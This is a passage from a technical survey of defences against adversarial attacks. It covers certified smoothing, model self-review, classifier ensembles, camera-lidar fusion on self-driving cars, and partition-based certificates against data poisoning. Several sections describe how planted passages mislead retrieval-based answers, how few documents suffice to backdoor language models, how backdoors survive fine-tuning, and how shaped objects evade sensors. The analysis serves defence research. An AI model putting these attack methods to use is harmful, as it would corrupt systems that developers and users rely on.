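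If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.5, a winning probability of 0.9 gives R = 0.64. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 values. A change of size 0.64 spread evenly over all of them shifts each value by less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A visible sticker would usually make a total change larger than R.

For text, one version deletes words instead of adding noise. Suppose the program keeps each word with probability q, and the model then answers correctly in a share p of runs on the clean text. An attacker inserts r words. With probability (1 − q)ʳ, none of them survives the deletion, and the run is the same as it would have been without the attack. The right answer therefore keeps a share of at least

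p(1 − q)ʳ.

If this is above one half, then with enough runs no insertion of r words can change the majority, whatever the words are.

The guarantee is strict, but it covers very little inserted text. If the program keeps one word in ten and the model is still right in 85% of runs, the bound is 0.502 for five inserted words and 0.452 for six. The bound must be above 0.5, so the guarantee covers five words. If the program keeps half the words, the guarantee does not cover even one. To cover a 15-word sentence, the model would have to be right 85% of the time while reading about one word in thirty. It might manage that when judging whether a long review is favourable, because the evidence is spread over the whole text, but it would usually miss a date that appears only once.

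Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves another bound of this type, for models that make a decision such as which of two answers is better. An attack's chance of success is at most one minus the average probability that the decision stays the same under small changes to the input. This bound also covers only attacks that make small changes. For other attacks, Maloyan uses a model fitted to experiments, which is not guaranteed to hold for new attacks.

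### Asking the model to check its own answer

A check that takes less computation is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is true. The probability it assigns to the word "True" is the confidence score. In the 2024 tests by Farquhar and colleagues, this method averaged 0.698, well below semantic entropy.

The order was usually reversed on errors that a model repeats every time. When Tan and colleagues tested four models on two sets of questions, self-review scored higher than semantic entropy on these errors in seven of the eight cases. Its scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, compared with 0.36 to 0.54 for semantic entropy. Judging an answer is a different task from producing one, so a model can sometimes fail at one but not the other. However, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Huang and colleagues that models without outside feedback often justify their errors instead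 of noticing them.

Self-review can be weaker when the answer comes from supplied text. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the two Qwen3 models scored 0.77 and 0.74 at judging their own answers to ordinary questions. On answers written from retrieved passages, they scored 0.57 and 0.54, close to chance. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such drop, so the weakness depends on the model. These tests did not include deliberately planted false passages.

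A planted passage further weakens the review, because the reviewer reads it too. If the passage gives a false date and the answer repeats it, the reviewer finds that the two match. An injected instruction can also influence both the answer and the review.

Removing the passage before the review lets the model check the answer against a separate source, what it learned in training. This can expose a false claim about a well-known fact. But systems retrieve passages mainly for information the training data lacks, such as this week's news or a company's own files, and on those subjects the model has nothing to check the answer against.

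## Altered images and objects shown to several classifiers or sensors

An altered image reaches every classifier in a group, just as a false passage reaches every run of the model that reads it. But if the classifiers differ enough, the image might fool only one, and the others could outvote it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", measured how often this happens.

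Szegedy and colleagues trained small networks to classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. They split its 60,000 training images in half. They trained networks A and B, which had different designs, on one half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the other. Each network misclassified about 2% of ordinary test digits. They then altered the test digits so that A misclassified all of them, and tested B and C on the altered digits. They repeated the test with the same alterations enlarged.

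| Share of digits misread | Smallest alterations that fooled A | Enlarged alterations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% |
| B (different design, same training images) | 26% | 98% |
| C (same design, different training images) | 6% | 43% |
| C, with random noise of about the same size | 2.4% | 2.7% |

When the alterations were enlarged, C misread 16 times as many altered digits as noisy ones, although it shared no training images with A. The two counts would have been about equal if the networks had failed independently. Even so, different training images protected C much better than a different design protected B.

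### Why separately trained networks share weaknesses

The most influential explanation comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). Photographs contain many patterns that help predict the right label. Some, like ears or wheels, are obvious to people. Others are faint and mean nothing to a person but predict the label well, and a small change to the image can erase or reverse them. Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust features.

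Training favours any pattern that improves accuracy, so a network learns both kinds. Two networks trained on the same photographs tend to learn the same faint patterns, and an attacker who changes those patterns misleads both. Separate halves of one collection also contain the same patterns, which would explain why alterations made for A worked on C. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the attacker has made an input that is difficult for most networks that could be trained on this data.

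A network may not be able to keep the useful patterns and discard the faint ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the non-robust features depend on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones. If so, giving each network its own set of features would probably reduce accuracy.

How well attacks transfer depends on the networks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), transfer was weaker between larger networks and between networks trained with altered images, a method called adversarial training. According to *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), attacks prepared against several models at once work consistently on convolutional networks, the older standard design for images, but less predictably on transformers, the design behind language models. A group that mixes the two designs may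 therefore be harder to fool, though attacks on the transformers may still succeed often.

### Combining weak defences

By 2017 researchers had proposed many defences against altered images, most of them weak. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, asked whether combining several weak defences could make a strong one. They tested three combinations against an adaptive attacker, who knows the whole defence, and the attacker fooled all three on every image tried.

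One combined defence classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and raises an alarm if the outputs differ too much. In its designers' tests, it separated altered digits from ordinary ones with 99.74% accuracy when the attacker did not know about it. An adaptive attacker, who did know about it, needed alterations 23% larger than those that defeated colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the alterations did not have to be any larger. The three outputs agreed more closely on the altered photographs than on the originals, with an average disagreement score of 0.168 for the altered photographs and 0.225 for the originals.

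Another combination used a general digit classifier and specialists, each trained to distinguish only some of the digits. The attacker made the general classifier and every relevant specialist agree on a wrong digit. This took alterations 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier.

The last combination used three detectors that different researchers had designed separately, and it flagged an image if any one of them did. Evading all three took alterations about 60% larger than were needed with no detector, but these were still too small for a person to see. The detectors missed many of the same images. Depending on the pair, an image that got past one detector also got past another 18% to 96% of the time.

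So combining defences forced the attacker to make a larger change, but less than twice as large, which matters little when the original change was invisible.

### Training networks to be different

The networks in these groups were not specifically trained to avoid each other's mistakes, but later methods added this to the training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019) proposed rewarding networks for agreeing on the right label while disagreeing about the wrong ones. For instance, three networks might all recognise a cat but have dog, frog and deer as their second choices. An alteration that pushes one network towards "dog" should then be less likely to push the others the same way.

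*TRS* (2021) penalises transfer more directly. For N networks, training minimises

(1/N) Σ L(i) + [2 / (N(N − 1))] Σ T(i, j).

L(i) is the ordinary training error of network i, so the first term is the average error. T(i, j) is a penalty on features of networks i and j that help attacks transfer between them, and the second term averages it over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The penalty is lower when the two networks are sensitive to different small changes in the image, and when each network's output changes smoothly. *Learning from Peers* (2025) lists several related methods, including DVERGE, which works on each network's non-robust features.

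Groups of this kind have often looked strong when first published but failed later tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports new tests of three on CIFAR-10. One was the diversity training from 2019. Another used an idea from error-correcting codes. It gave each label a string of bits and trained a separate network to predict each bit, so that a few wrong predictions would not change the answer. The third took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers at different levels of precision, and its accuracy under attack fell to 1.5%.

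*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested a newer design that combines answers from several layers of one network. The network reads the image at several resolutions with random noise added.

| Defence | Accuracy under attack, earlier test | Accuracy under attack, later test |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity training, CIFAR-10 | 48% | 0% |
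| Error-correcting codes, CIFAR-10 | 57% | under 5% |
| Several layers and resolutions, CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| Several layers and resolutions, CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

The later tests used the same size limit for alterations as the earlier tests, but their attacks were better suited to each defence. Such tests can also be wrong. In an earlier version of the report by Zhang and colleagues, a bug allowed alterations ten times too large. One of the defence's designers found the bug, and the table uses the corrected figures.

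These results don't show that every such method fails, since *TRS*, for example, is newer than the 2020 tests. But Zhang and colleagues observe that adversarial training is the only defence of this experimental kind that has lasted, and it strengthens each network instead of relying on differences between networks.

Making individual networks harder to fool can also make them more alike. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) examines groups of networks whose outputs are constrained to change only slowly as the image changes. The constraint made each network harder to fool, but it also made attacks transfer more easily between networks, which weakened the group. A proposed remedy, LOTOS, reduced the transfer and made the groups more robust to attackers without access to the networks' internals. The increase in transfer seems to conflict with the 2017 result that adversarial training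 reduces it. But the training methods differ, and the two studies may also measure transfer differently. Fewer attacks might work on a second network overall even if a larger share of those that fool the first carry over.

### How much an alarm can add

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, for small alterations, detecting an altered input is closely linked to classifying it correctly. This holds even though raising an alarm when networks disagree looks easier than choosing the right answer, as it was with two chronometers.

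In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust at distance d on an image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered image within distance d of x. An ordinary classifier cannot reject images, so it is robust at distance d only if it labels x and all those altered images correctly. Distance can be any proper measure of how much two images differ.

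Tramèr showed that anyone who has a detector robust at distance d can build a classifier robust at distance d/2. Given an image z, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all images within d/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose z is an altered version of x within d/2 of it. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within d of x, so if it accepts z, the label is right. If it rejects z, the search must find an accepted image, because the detector accepts x and x is within d/2 of z. The search may find a different image, y, first, but y is also within d/2 of z. That puts y within d of x, so its label is right too.

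The same relationship holds for copied data. With three copies of a bit, a reader can detect one or two flipped copies, because the copies no longer match, but can correct only one, by taking the majority. Detection therefore handles twice as many errors as correction, just as the detector handles twice the distance.

The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier robust at distance d/2 gives a detector robust at distance d, which rejects an image if any other image within d/2 of it gets a different label. If this detector accepts an altered image z within d of the original image x, the point halfway between them is within d/2 of both and must have the same label as both, so z has the right label. This detector may reject more unaltered images, because it rejects any within d/2 of the boundary between two labels.

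The search makes the classifier far too slow to use. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. If each can change by up to four brightness steps in either direction, there are up to 9³⁰⁷² images to search, a number with more than 2,900 digits. The theorem is useful for checking published claims. If a detector's results imply that a classifier, even a slow one, could be much better than any known one, then either the results are wrong or the designers have made an unrecognised breakthrough.

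Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than the best one known. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at distance 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at distance 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another claim, for handwritten digits, covered alterations larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker allowed that much change could often replace the digit with a different one.

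The theorem does not refute these claims, because slow classifiers might be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts this, because the slow classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and the evidence suggests that a shortage of data, not computing, limits robustness. A likelier explanation for the claims is that most of the designers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had already reported that many of ten earlier detectors failed even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use.

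Results for certified defences closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% for changes of up to four brightness steps, and a comparable detector had 37% for changes of up to eight.

A group of classifiers that raises an alarm when its members disagree is a detector in Tramèr's sense, so the theorem also applies to it. With current methods, a designer should therefore expect an alarm to at most double the size of alteration the system can withstand, and should distrust any test that shows much more.

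The proof does not cover stickers because the step that adds d/2 to d/2 fails for them. People usually measure a sticker by the area it covers, and these sizes do not add up as distances do. Small stickers in opposite corners of a picture are two small changes, but a single sticker covering both corners would have to be nearly as large as the picture.

### Sensors that measure different things

Classifiers given the same image can differ only in how they process it. A self-driving car can instead compare sensors that work on different physical principles. Cameras record colour and brightness. Lidar measures distances with laser pulses to capture an object's shape, and radar does something similar with radio waves. Combining their data is called sensor fusion. A poster or painted pattern can fool a camera but barely affects lidar, so an attacker needs more than a surface pattern to mislead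 both.

How much more depends on the rule for combining the sensors, and on whether the attacker wants to hide a real obstacle or create a false one:

| The car brakes if | To hide an obstacle, an attacker must fool | To create a false one, an attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|
| either of two sensors reports one | both | one |
| both of two sensors report one | one | both |
| at least two of three sensors report one | two | two |

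With two sensors, a stricter rule against one attack makes the other easier. A third sensor removes this trade-off, but the table shows only how many sensors the attacker has to fool, not whether a single action can fool several at once.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) showed that an ordinary-looking object can be shaped so that neither camera nor lidar software detects it. This is possible because an object's shape affects both the camera image and the lidar measurements. The researchers inserted a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car into 100 recorded road scenes, and tested four pairings of camera and lidar software from two open-source driving systems, Baidu Apollo and Autoware. They counted a success only if both the camera and the lidar software missed the object, so even a car that brakes when either one detects something would not have braked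 for it. Both missed the cone and the bench in every scene, and the toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes.

The points on the cone's surface had moved by about 3.3 centimetres on average. Random dents of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. So a car that usually detects cones dented by accident may still miss one that an attacker has shaped.

Physical tests gave similar results. In lidar data from a real vehicle, the software detected a specially shaped 75-centimetre cube in 1 of 108 frames and an ordinary cube in 84 of 99. In a miniature road scene, a real camera and lidar both missed a small version of the cone at 18 of 20 positions. In a driving simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the cone in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary one.

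The attackers in this study had full knowledge of the car's software, although objects made for one software pairing also worked on another about 75% of the time. Cao and colleagues did not test a complete car on a road. They tested only systems that interpret each sensor separately and then combine the results by fixed rules, and the software is now several years old. The best defence they tried, smoothing the camera and lidar data, lowered the attack's success rate to 66% against an attacker who had not adapted to it.

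They suggest adding radar or more cameras and lidars at different angles. This would probably make it harder to find a shape that fools all the sensors, but shape affects radar too. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a later attack that used a single object against camera, lidar and radar together.

False obstacles raise the same problem. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, simulated a false object that appeared at the same position in the camera image and the lidar data, and found that this agreement could defeat sensor fusion. Checking the two sensors against each other would not expose the object, because their data agree. Khan inserted the false signals directly into the data, so the study does not show how hard they would be to produce on a road. An attacker would have to match two separate signals in place and time, a difficulty that a single shaped object avoids.

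### When fusion depends on one sensor

An attacker sometimes needs to fool only one of a car's two sensors. The 2026 survey cites a 2022 attack in which false lidar signals alone deceived all eight perception programs tested, including some that also used a camera.

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much each sensor matters in five systems that combine a camera with radar. They corrupted one sensor at a time in recorded driving data, using eight kinds of blur or distortion for the camera and three kinds of error for the radar.

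The strongest vertical motion blur lowered detection scores by 25% in the two systems that detect objects. Removing 70% of the radar points lowered these scores by only 3%, and the most harmful radar error, which made distances wrong by 200%, lowered them by 4% and 8%. In the other three systems, which estimate distances, the same blur made average errors two to five times as large, while the worst radar errors increased them by 13% to 21%.

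These results partly favour fusion, since an attacker who controls only the radar can do little harm. But that is because the systems rely mainly on the camera. Zhou and colleagues explain that the object detectors usually find possible objects in the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that match them. This discards most false radar points, but it also discards correct ones from an object the camera has missed, which is when a second sensor would be most useful. In the table's terms, an attacker needs to fool only one sensor to hide an obstacle from such a system, however many sensors the car has.

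The study did not include camera-only systems, so it does not show how much the radar reduced the damage from blur. The corruptions were also general, and an attack designed for a particular system might do more harm through either sensor.

Zhou and colleagues recommend estimating how reliable each sensor is at any moment, comparing the sensors with each other, and relying on the more reliable one when they disagree. They cite earlier work in which such comparisons exposed faults and attacks, but they did not test the idea on these five systems. It should work best against an attack that affects only one sensor, such as a painted pattern or a blurred lens. Switching to the other sensor can help only if the system also makes a separate decision from that sensor's data before any shared network combines data from both.

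Another option is to interpret the same sensor's data in a different way, as a check based on airspeed does for an aircraft's angle of attack. The altered cone was still a solid object about a metre high, and the lidar still received reflections from it, but the network that interpreted them failed. A simple rule to brake for anything solid above the road surface, without trying to recognise it, would probably have stopped the car, though Cao and colleagues did not test one. Such a rule would also make the car brake for steam, spray and drifting plastic bags. Sudden stops in traffic are dangerous too, so a designer would have to measure how often the rule causes false alarms before relying on it.

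## Training data divided among separately trained models

Altered images and shaped objects fool models already in use, whereas data poisoning happens during training and affects every copy of a model alike. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, therefore proposed dividing the training data instead of copying the model. Each model trains on its own part, so one planted example can reach only one model. This gives the defender a known limit on how many channels an attacker can corrupt, which the earlier AI cases lacked.

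### One example, one vote

The method has three steps:

1. Calculate a number from the content of each training example, using a fixed rule called a hash function, and use that number to assign the example to one of k parts.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show each new input to all k models and return the answer with the most votes.

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If a program assigned examples to the parts in turn, an attacker who inserted one at the front would push every later example into a different part and might change all the models. The same part must also always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random numbers that training uses.

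Now suppose an attacker inserts one example. It goes into one part, and the other k − 1 parts stay the same, so their models stay the same and vote as before. Deleting an example also affects only one part. The worst that a single change can do is to move one vote from the winning answer to the runner-up. If the winner has a votes and the runner-up has b, then after r changes the winner has at least a − r votes and any rival has at most b + r. The winner is still ahead if

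a − r > b + r, or r < (a − b)/2.

The attacker therefore cannot change the answer without making more changes than half the winning margin. A proven limit of this kind is called a certificate. For example, if 50 models vote 35 to 12, with the other three votes going elsewhere, the margin is 23 and the certificate is 11, which is half the margin rounded down. Eleven changes leave the winner ahead by at least 24 to 23, but a twelfth could reverse the result. An altered example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part, so the same vote is safe against only five altered examples.

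The proof does not require the models to fail independently, and it holds for any content the attacker writes, even if the attacker knows the whole system and chooses which parts to corrupt. The defender does not need to start with clean data either. If the training set already contains up to 11 planted examples, removing them would not change this answer. The answer may still be wrong, because the certificate does not cover mistakes the models would make without poisoning.

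### The cost of small parts

A unanimous vote among k models gives a certificate of about k/2, so stronger guarantees need more parts. More parts leave fewer examples for each model, which makes the models less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured this with handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs:

| Images | Parts | Examples per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Median certificate |
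|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77% | 96% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 50% | 93% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | about 780 | 74% | 89% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | about 390 | 36% | 56% | 4 |

The median certificate is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images still have a correct answer that the attacker provably cannot change. With 1,000 parts, the vote was right on fewer than half of the photographs, so there is no median certificate.

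These were the first certificates against general poisoning. The difference between the results on digits and photographs explains much of the later work. A model trained on only 20 digits is right half the time, and its mistakes are spread over nine wrong answers, so a vote among 3,000 such models works well. Models need far more examples to learn photographs, and when the photographs were divided into more than 50 parts, the models lost so much accuracy that their votes split and the certificates shrank.

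Accuracy fell further on a harder task. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) used 1.28 million downsized photographs in 1,000 categories. One model trained on all of them was right 52.5% of the time, a vote among three models 35.9%, and a vote among 16 only 18.3%. The 16 models together took 2.9 hours to train, compared with 5.3 for the single model, because each could be smaller. However, they were nearly six times slower at answering.

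This trade-off may be unavoidable. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that if a task takes n clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n planted examples in a training set of N. The intuition is that if one example in n is bad, any n examples will include about one bad one on average. Dividing N examples into parts of size n produces N/n models and can certify robustness to up to half that many planted examples, which is already close to the limit.

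The conjecture has been proved only for some simple tasks. If it holds in general, the way to improve the certificate is to find models that learn from fewer examples. Training on varied copies of each image did this, so the data could be divided into more parts with similar accuracy. The certificates roughly doubled for the small photographs and more than tripled for the traffic signs.

The original proof assumes that one planted example is enough to control a model, so the certificate can also improve if models are harder to control than that. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many changed labels each part's model can withstand and uses these numbers to certify the whole group. When the individual models were robust, splitting the data into a few parts gave stronger guarantees than splitting it into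 a very large number. So far the method works only for attacks that change labels, and the exact calculation applies to very wide networks.

### Certificates for generated text

An image classifier chooses one label from a list, while a language model writes a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words), each of which depends on the ones before it. A planted training example that changes the third token may therefore change all the later ones. A model can also word an answer in many ways, and most changes of wording do no harm.

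*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) distinguishes two guarantees. Stability means the attacker cannot change the generated text at all, while validity means the attacker cannot make the models produce a particular harmful text, though the wording may change in other ways. The paper's method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates how many votes an attacker would have to change for a chosen harmful token to win.

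The two numbers can be far apart. Suppose 50 models vote on the next word, and three harmless words get 20, 18 and 12 votes. Moving two votes from the first word to the second changes the winner, so stability holds against at most one change. A harmful word that no model chose would need 14 votes to beat all three. With 13 it could at best tie, because at least one of the three words would have 13 or more of the remaining 37 votes.

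Ghitu and Wicker tested this on an agent's choice of tool. They divided 50,000 examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100, then further trained (fine-tuned) a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, on each part. The copies' vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the original model. For the median test case, making the agent call a different valid tool would take at least 249 changes to the training data, close to the maximum of 250 for 500 models.

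The paper describes this as resistance to poisoning 0.5% of the data. That is correct for examples that an attacker inserts or deletes. But the paper's definition of a change counts an altered example twice, so altering 125 examples, or 0.25% of the data, could be enough to defeat the defense.

Longer answers get weaker guarantees. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker divided preference data, in which people have marked the better of two answers, into 20 parts. With ordinary voting, a single change to the data could not alter about the first six tokens, on average. Against nine changes, the guarantee covered half a token or less. The guarantee of validity, meaning that an attacker cannot force a particular unsafe answer, lasted longer. It held for 20 to 25 tokens against one change and for eight or nine tokens against nine.

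Dividing the data also protected against an actual attack much larger than the certificate covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The trigger made the model mention a chosen company, politician or topic. In the three cases where the attack worked best on a single model, it succeeded 40% to 49% of the time. Against the vote among 20 models, it succeeded less than 6% of the time in every case.

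The certificate cannot explain this, because 20 models can guarantee safety against at most ten changes, and every part would have contained about 10% poisoned data. One possible reason is that each model saw only a twentieth of the poisoned examples and learned the backdoor less well. Another is that voting suppresses a backdoor that works less than half the time in each model. If each model alone would mention the company 40% of the time, the majority at any point in the text will usually write something else. By the same reasoning, voting would make a backdoor that worked 80% of the time in each model more reliable, as it does with a false passage when one model answers many times. The published figures do not include the success rate for each part's model, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

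The main practical problem is the amount of computing each answer requires. To get the strongest guarantee, all the models must vote on each token before any of them can continue. With 500 models on one graphics processor, the response time rose from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds. Running the models in parallel can restore the speed but does not reduce the total computing. Fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times faster, because the models could share the rest of the computation, but it also lowered the vote's accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

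### The 250-document result

Whether certificates of this size are useful depends on how many examples an attacker needs. Souly, Rando and colleagues measured this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) for pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of mostly public text. Earlier researchers usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

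Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in the training text to teach the models a backdoor that would make them write gibberish after a trigger. They used three random starting points for each setting, making 72 models in total. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

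Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 planted examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the fine-tuning dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) sets out the limits of this result. The backdoor made models write gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. A backdoor that makes an agent steal data might need more documents. But 250 web documents is a small number for an attacker to publish, and the result gives no reason to expect that larger training sets will weaken their effect.

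Certifying an answer against 250 insertions requires a winning margin of more than 500 votes if a tie might go the wrong way. That takes about 500 models even if they all agree, and nearly 1,100 if the votes split in the same proportions as the 35-to-12 vote.

Dividing the training data among separately trained models is hardly practical for a pretrained language model. Souly and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens, or about 20 tokens per parameter. Splitting that data among 500 models would leave each with 520 million tokens, enough at the same ratio for a model with only 26 million parameters. Giving each of 500 full-sized models its own 260 billion tokens would take 130 trillion tokens.

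### If every part needs its own 250 documents

Together, the two results suggest that dividing the data may protect against more planted documents than the certificate guarantees. The certificate assumes that one planted document is enough to control a model, but in the experiments even 100 were not enough. If an attack needs about 250 documents regardless of the amount of clean text, an attacker would probably have to plant about 250 in each of a majority of the parts.

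If a developer divides the 260 billion tokens into 11 parts, each part has about 24 billion tokens. By the same rule, that is enough for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, which is within the range Souly and colleagues tested. An attacker who publishes 250 documents gets about 23 into each part, far fewer than the number of documents that failed to poison a model. Poisoning six of the 11 models would take 6 × 250 = 1,500 documents if the attacker can choose where each one goes, or about 2,750 if the hash spreads them evenly. The certificate for 11 models covers at most five poisoned documents.

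This reasoning is untested. Souly and colleagues did not divide their data or have models vote, and the number of documents needed might be lower for the smaller models or for other kinds of attack. Another major drawback for the developer is that 11 models of this size are unlikely to match one with 13 billion parameters.

The nearest evidence comes from image classifiers. Wang and Feizi pointed out that, beyond the certificate, dividing the data helps only if an attack depends on the number of poisoned examples. If it depended only on their share, every part would contain the same share and every model would be as badly poisoned as before. They planted photographs with a black square in the middle and a false label, then measured how often the square made the classifier choose that label:

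| Size of the square | Planted photographs | Attack success, one model | Attack success, vote among 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70% | 23% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95% | 84% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 384 | 98% | 97% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67% | 0.4% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 81% | 2% |

If only the number of the attacker's photographs in each part mattered, an attack on the vote among 16 models should have needed about 16 times as many photographs as an attack on one model. The single-pixel results are consistent with this, because even 3,843 photographs, or about 240 per part, almost never succeeded. With the larger square, however, 384 photographs worked better against the vote than 128 did against one model, so the attack needed no more than three times as many. Wang and Feizi also used smaller models for the parts, which may have affected both results. A developer could therefore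 expect some extra protection from dividing the data, but the amount would depend on the attack and might be small against a strong one.

Some damage does depend on the share of bad data. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that when part of the training text is corrupted at random, the general loss of quality follows an approximate power law in the corrupted share. Dividing the text leaves that share the same in every part, so it should not protect against this kind of damage.

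The attacker's ability to choose which part to target also matters, although the certificate already allows for it. Levine and Feizi used the sum of an image's pixel values as their hash, which an attacker can also calculate. Wang and Feizi replaced it with a randomly weighted sum of the pixel values. If the developer keeps the weights secret, an attacker cannot easily target particular parts.

### What the separate models still share

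Every certificate covers only changes to the data that the developer divided among the models, and not anything else that goes into all of them, most importantly a shared pretrained model.

The 500 tool-calling models all began as the same copy of OLMo. If someone had planted a backdoor in OLMo's pretraining text, all 500 would have started with it, and the certificate of 249 would have given no protection. But the certificate was so high partly because the models shared this starting point. Each part of the training data had only 100 examples for 150 tools, too few to teach a model every tool from scratch, so much of the models' agreement must have come from what OLMo had already learned.

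Levine and Feizi made a similar trade in a second version of their method, for attacks that change only the labels. All the models share one feature-extracting network, trained on the whole set of images without labels, and each model then learns from the labels in its own part. With 1,000 parts, this raised accuracy on the small photographs from 45% to 89%, and the median certificate became 392 changed labels. The guarantee holds only if the images are trustworthy, because an attacker who can also plant images could influence every vote through the shared network.

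The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning can remove a backdoor from a shared model. Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models further on German questions with English answers, the opposite of the planted behaviour. The backdoor almost disappeared from an open model, Pythia-6.9B, and its success rate fell below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo after 100 such examples. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does cannot train against it so directly. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites their work as showing that poisoned behaviour survives later training, which is hard to reconcile with their results.

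In other tests, backdoors survived fine-tuning. One in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) still worked about 40% of the time after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task. The model's accuracy on that task was 91.55%, against 91.68% for a model with no backdoor, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that further fine-tuning sometimes erased an agent's backdoor, but in other cases rerouted it or left it partly or fully working.

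Model size may also affect how much poisoning persists, though researchers disagree about the direction. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) simulated an attacker who posts in public web discussions to make models favour one of two named entities. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. However, Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. Hubinger's team planted the backdoors during fine-tuning rather than pretraining, which may explain the difference.

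A developer could build different parts of the system from different companies' pretrained models. This would protect against a backdoor introduced by one company's staff or suppliers. It would be less effective against planted web pages, because the companies' training text overlaps and the same 250 documents could end up in several of the models.

The models also share suppliers of fine-tuning data. The certificate counts examples, but attackers often control accounts, websites or contractors. If one contractor wrote or labelled 5,000 of the 50,000 tool-calling examples, the hash would put about ten of them in each of the 500 parts, and one dishonest contractor could influence every model. The developer could instead hash the contractor's name, so that all of a contractor's work goes into the same part. The proof still works, but it counts contractors instead of examples. The parts would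 be less equal in size, and an attacker who could pose as many contractors would defeat the scheme. Wang and Feizi mention a related method that divides data by when the developer collected it, which can guarantee safety against attacks that start late or last only a short time.

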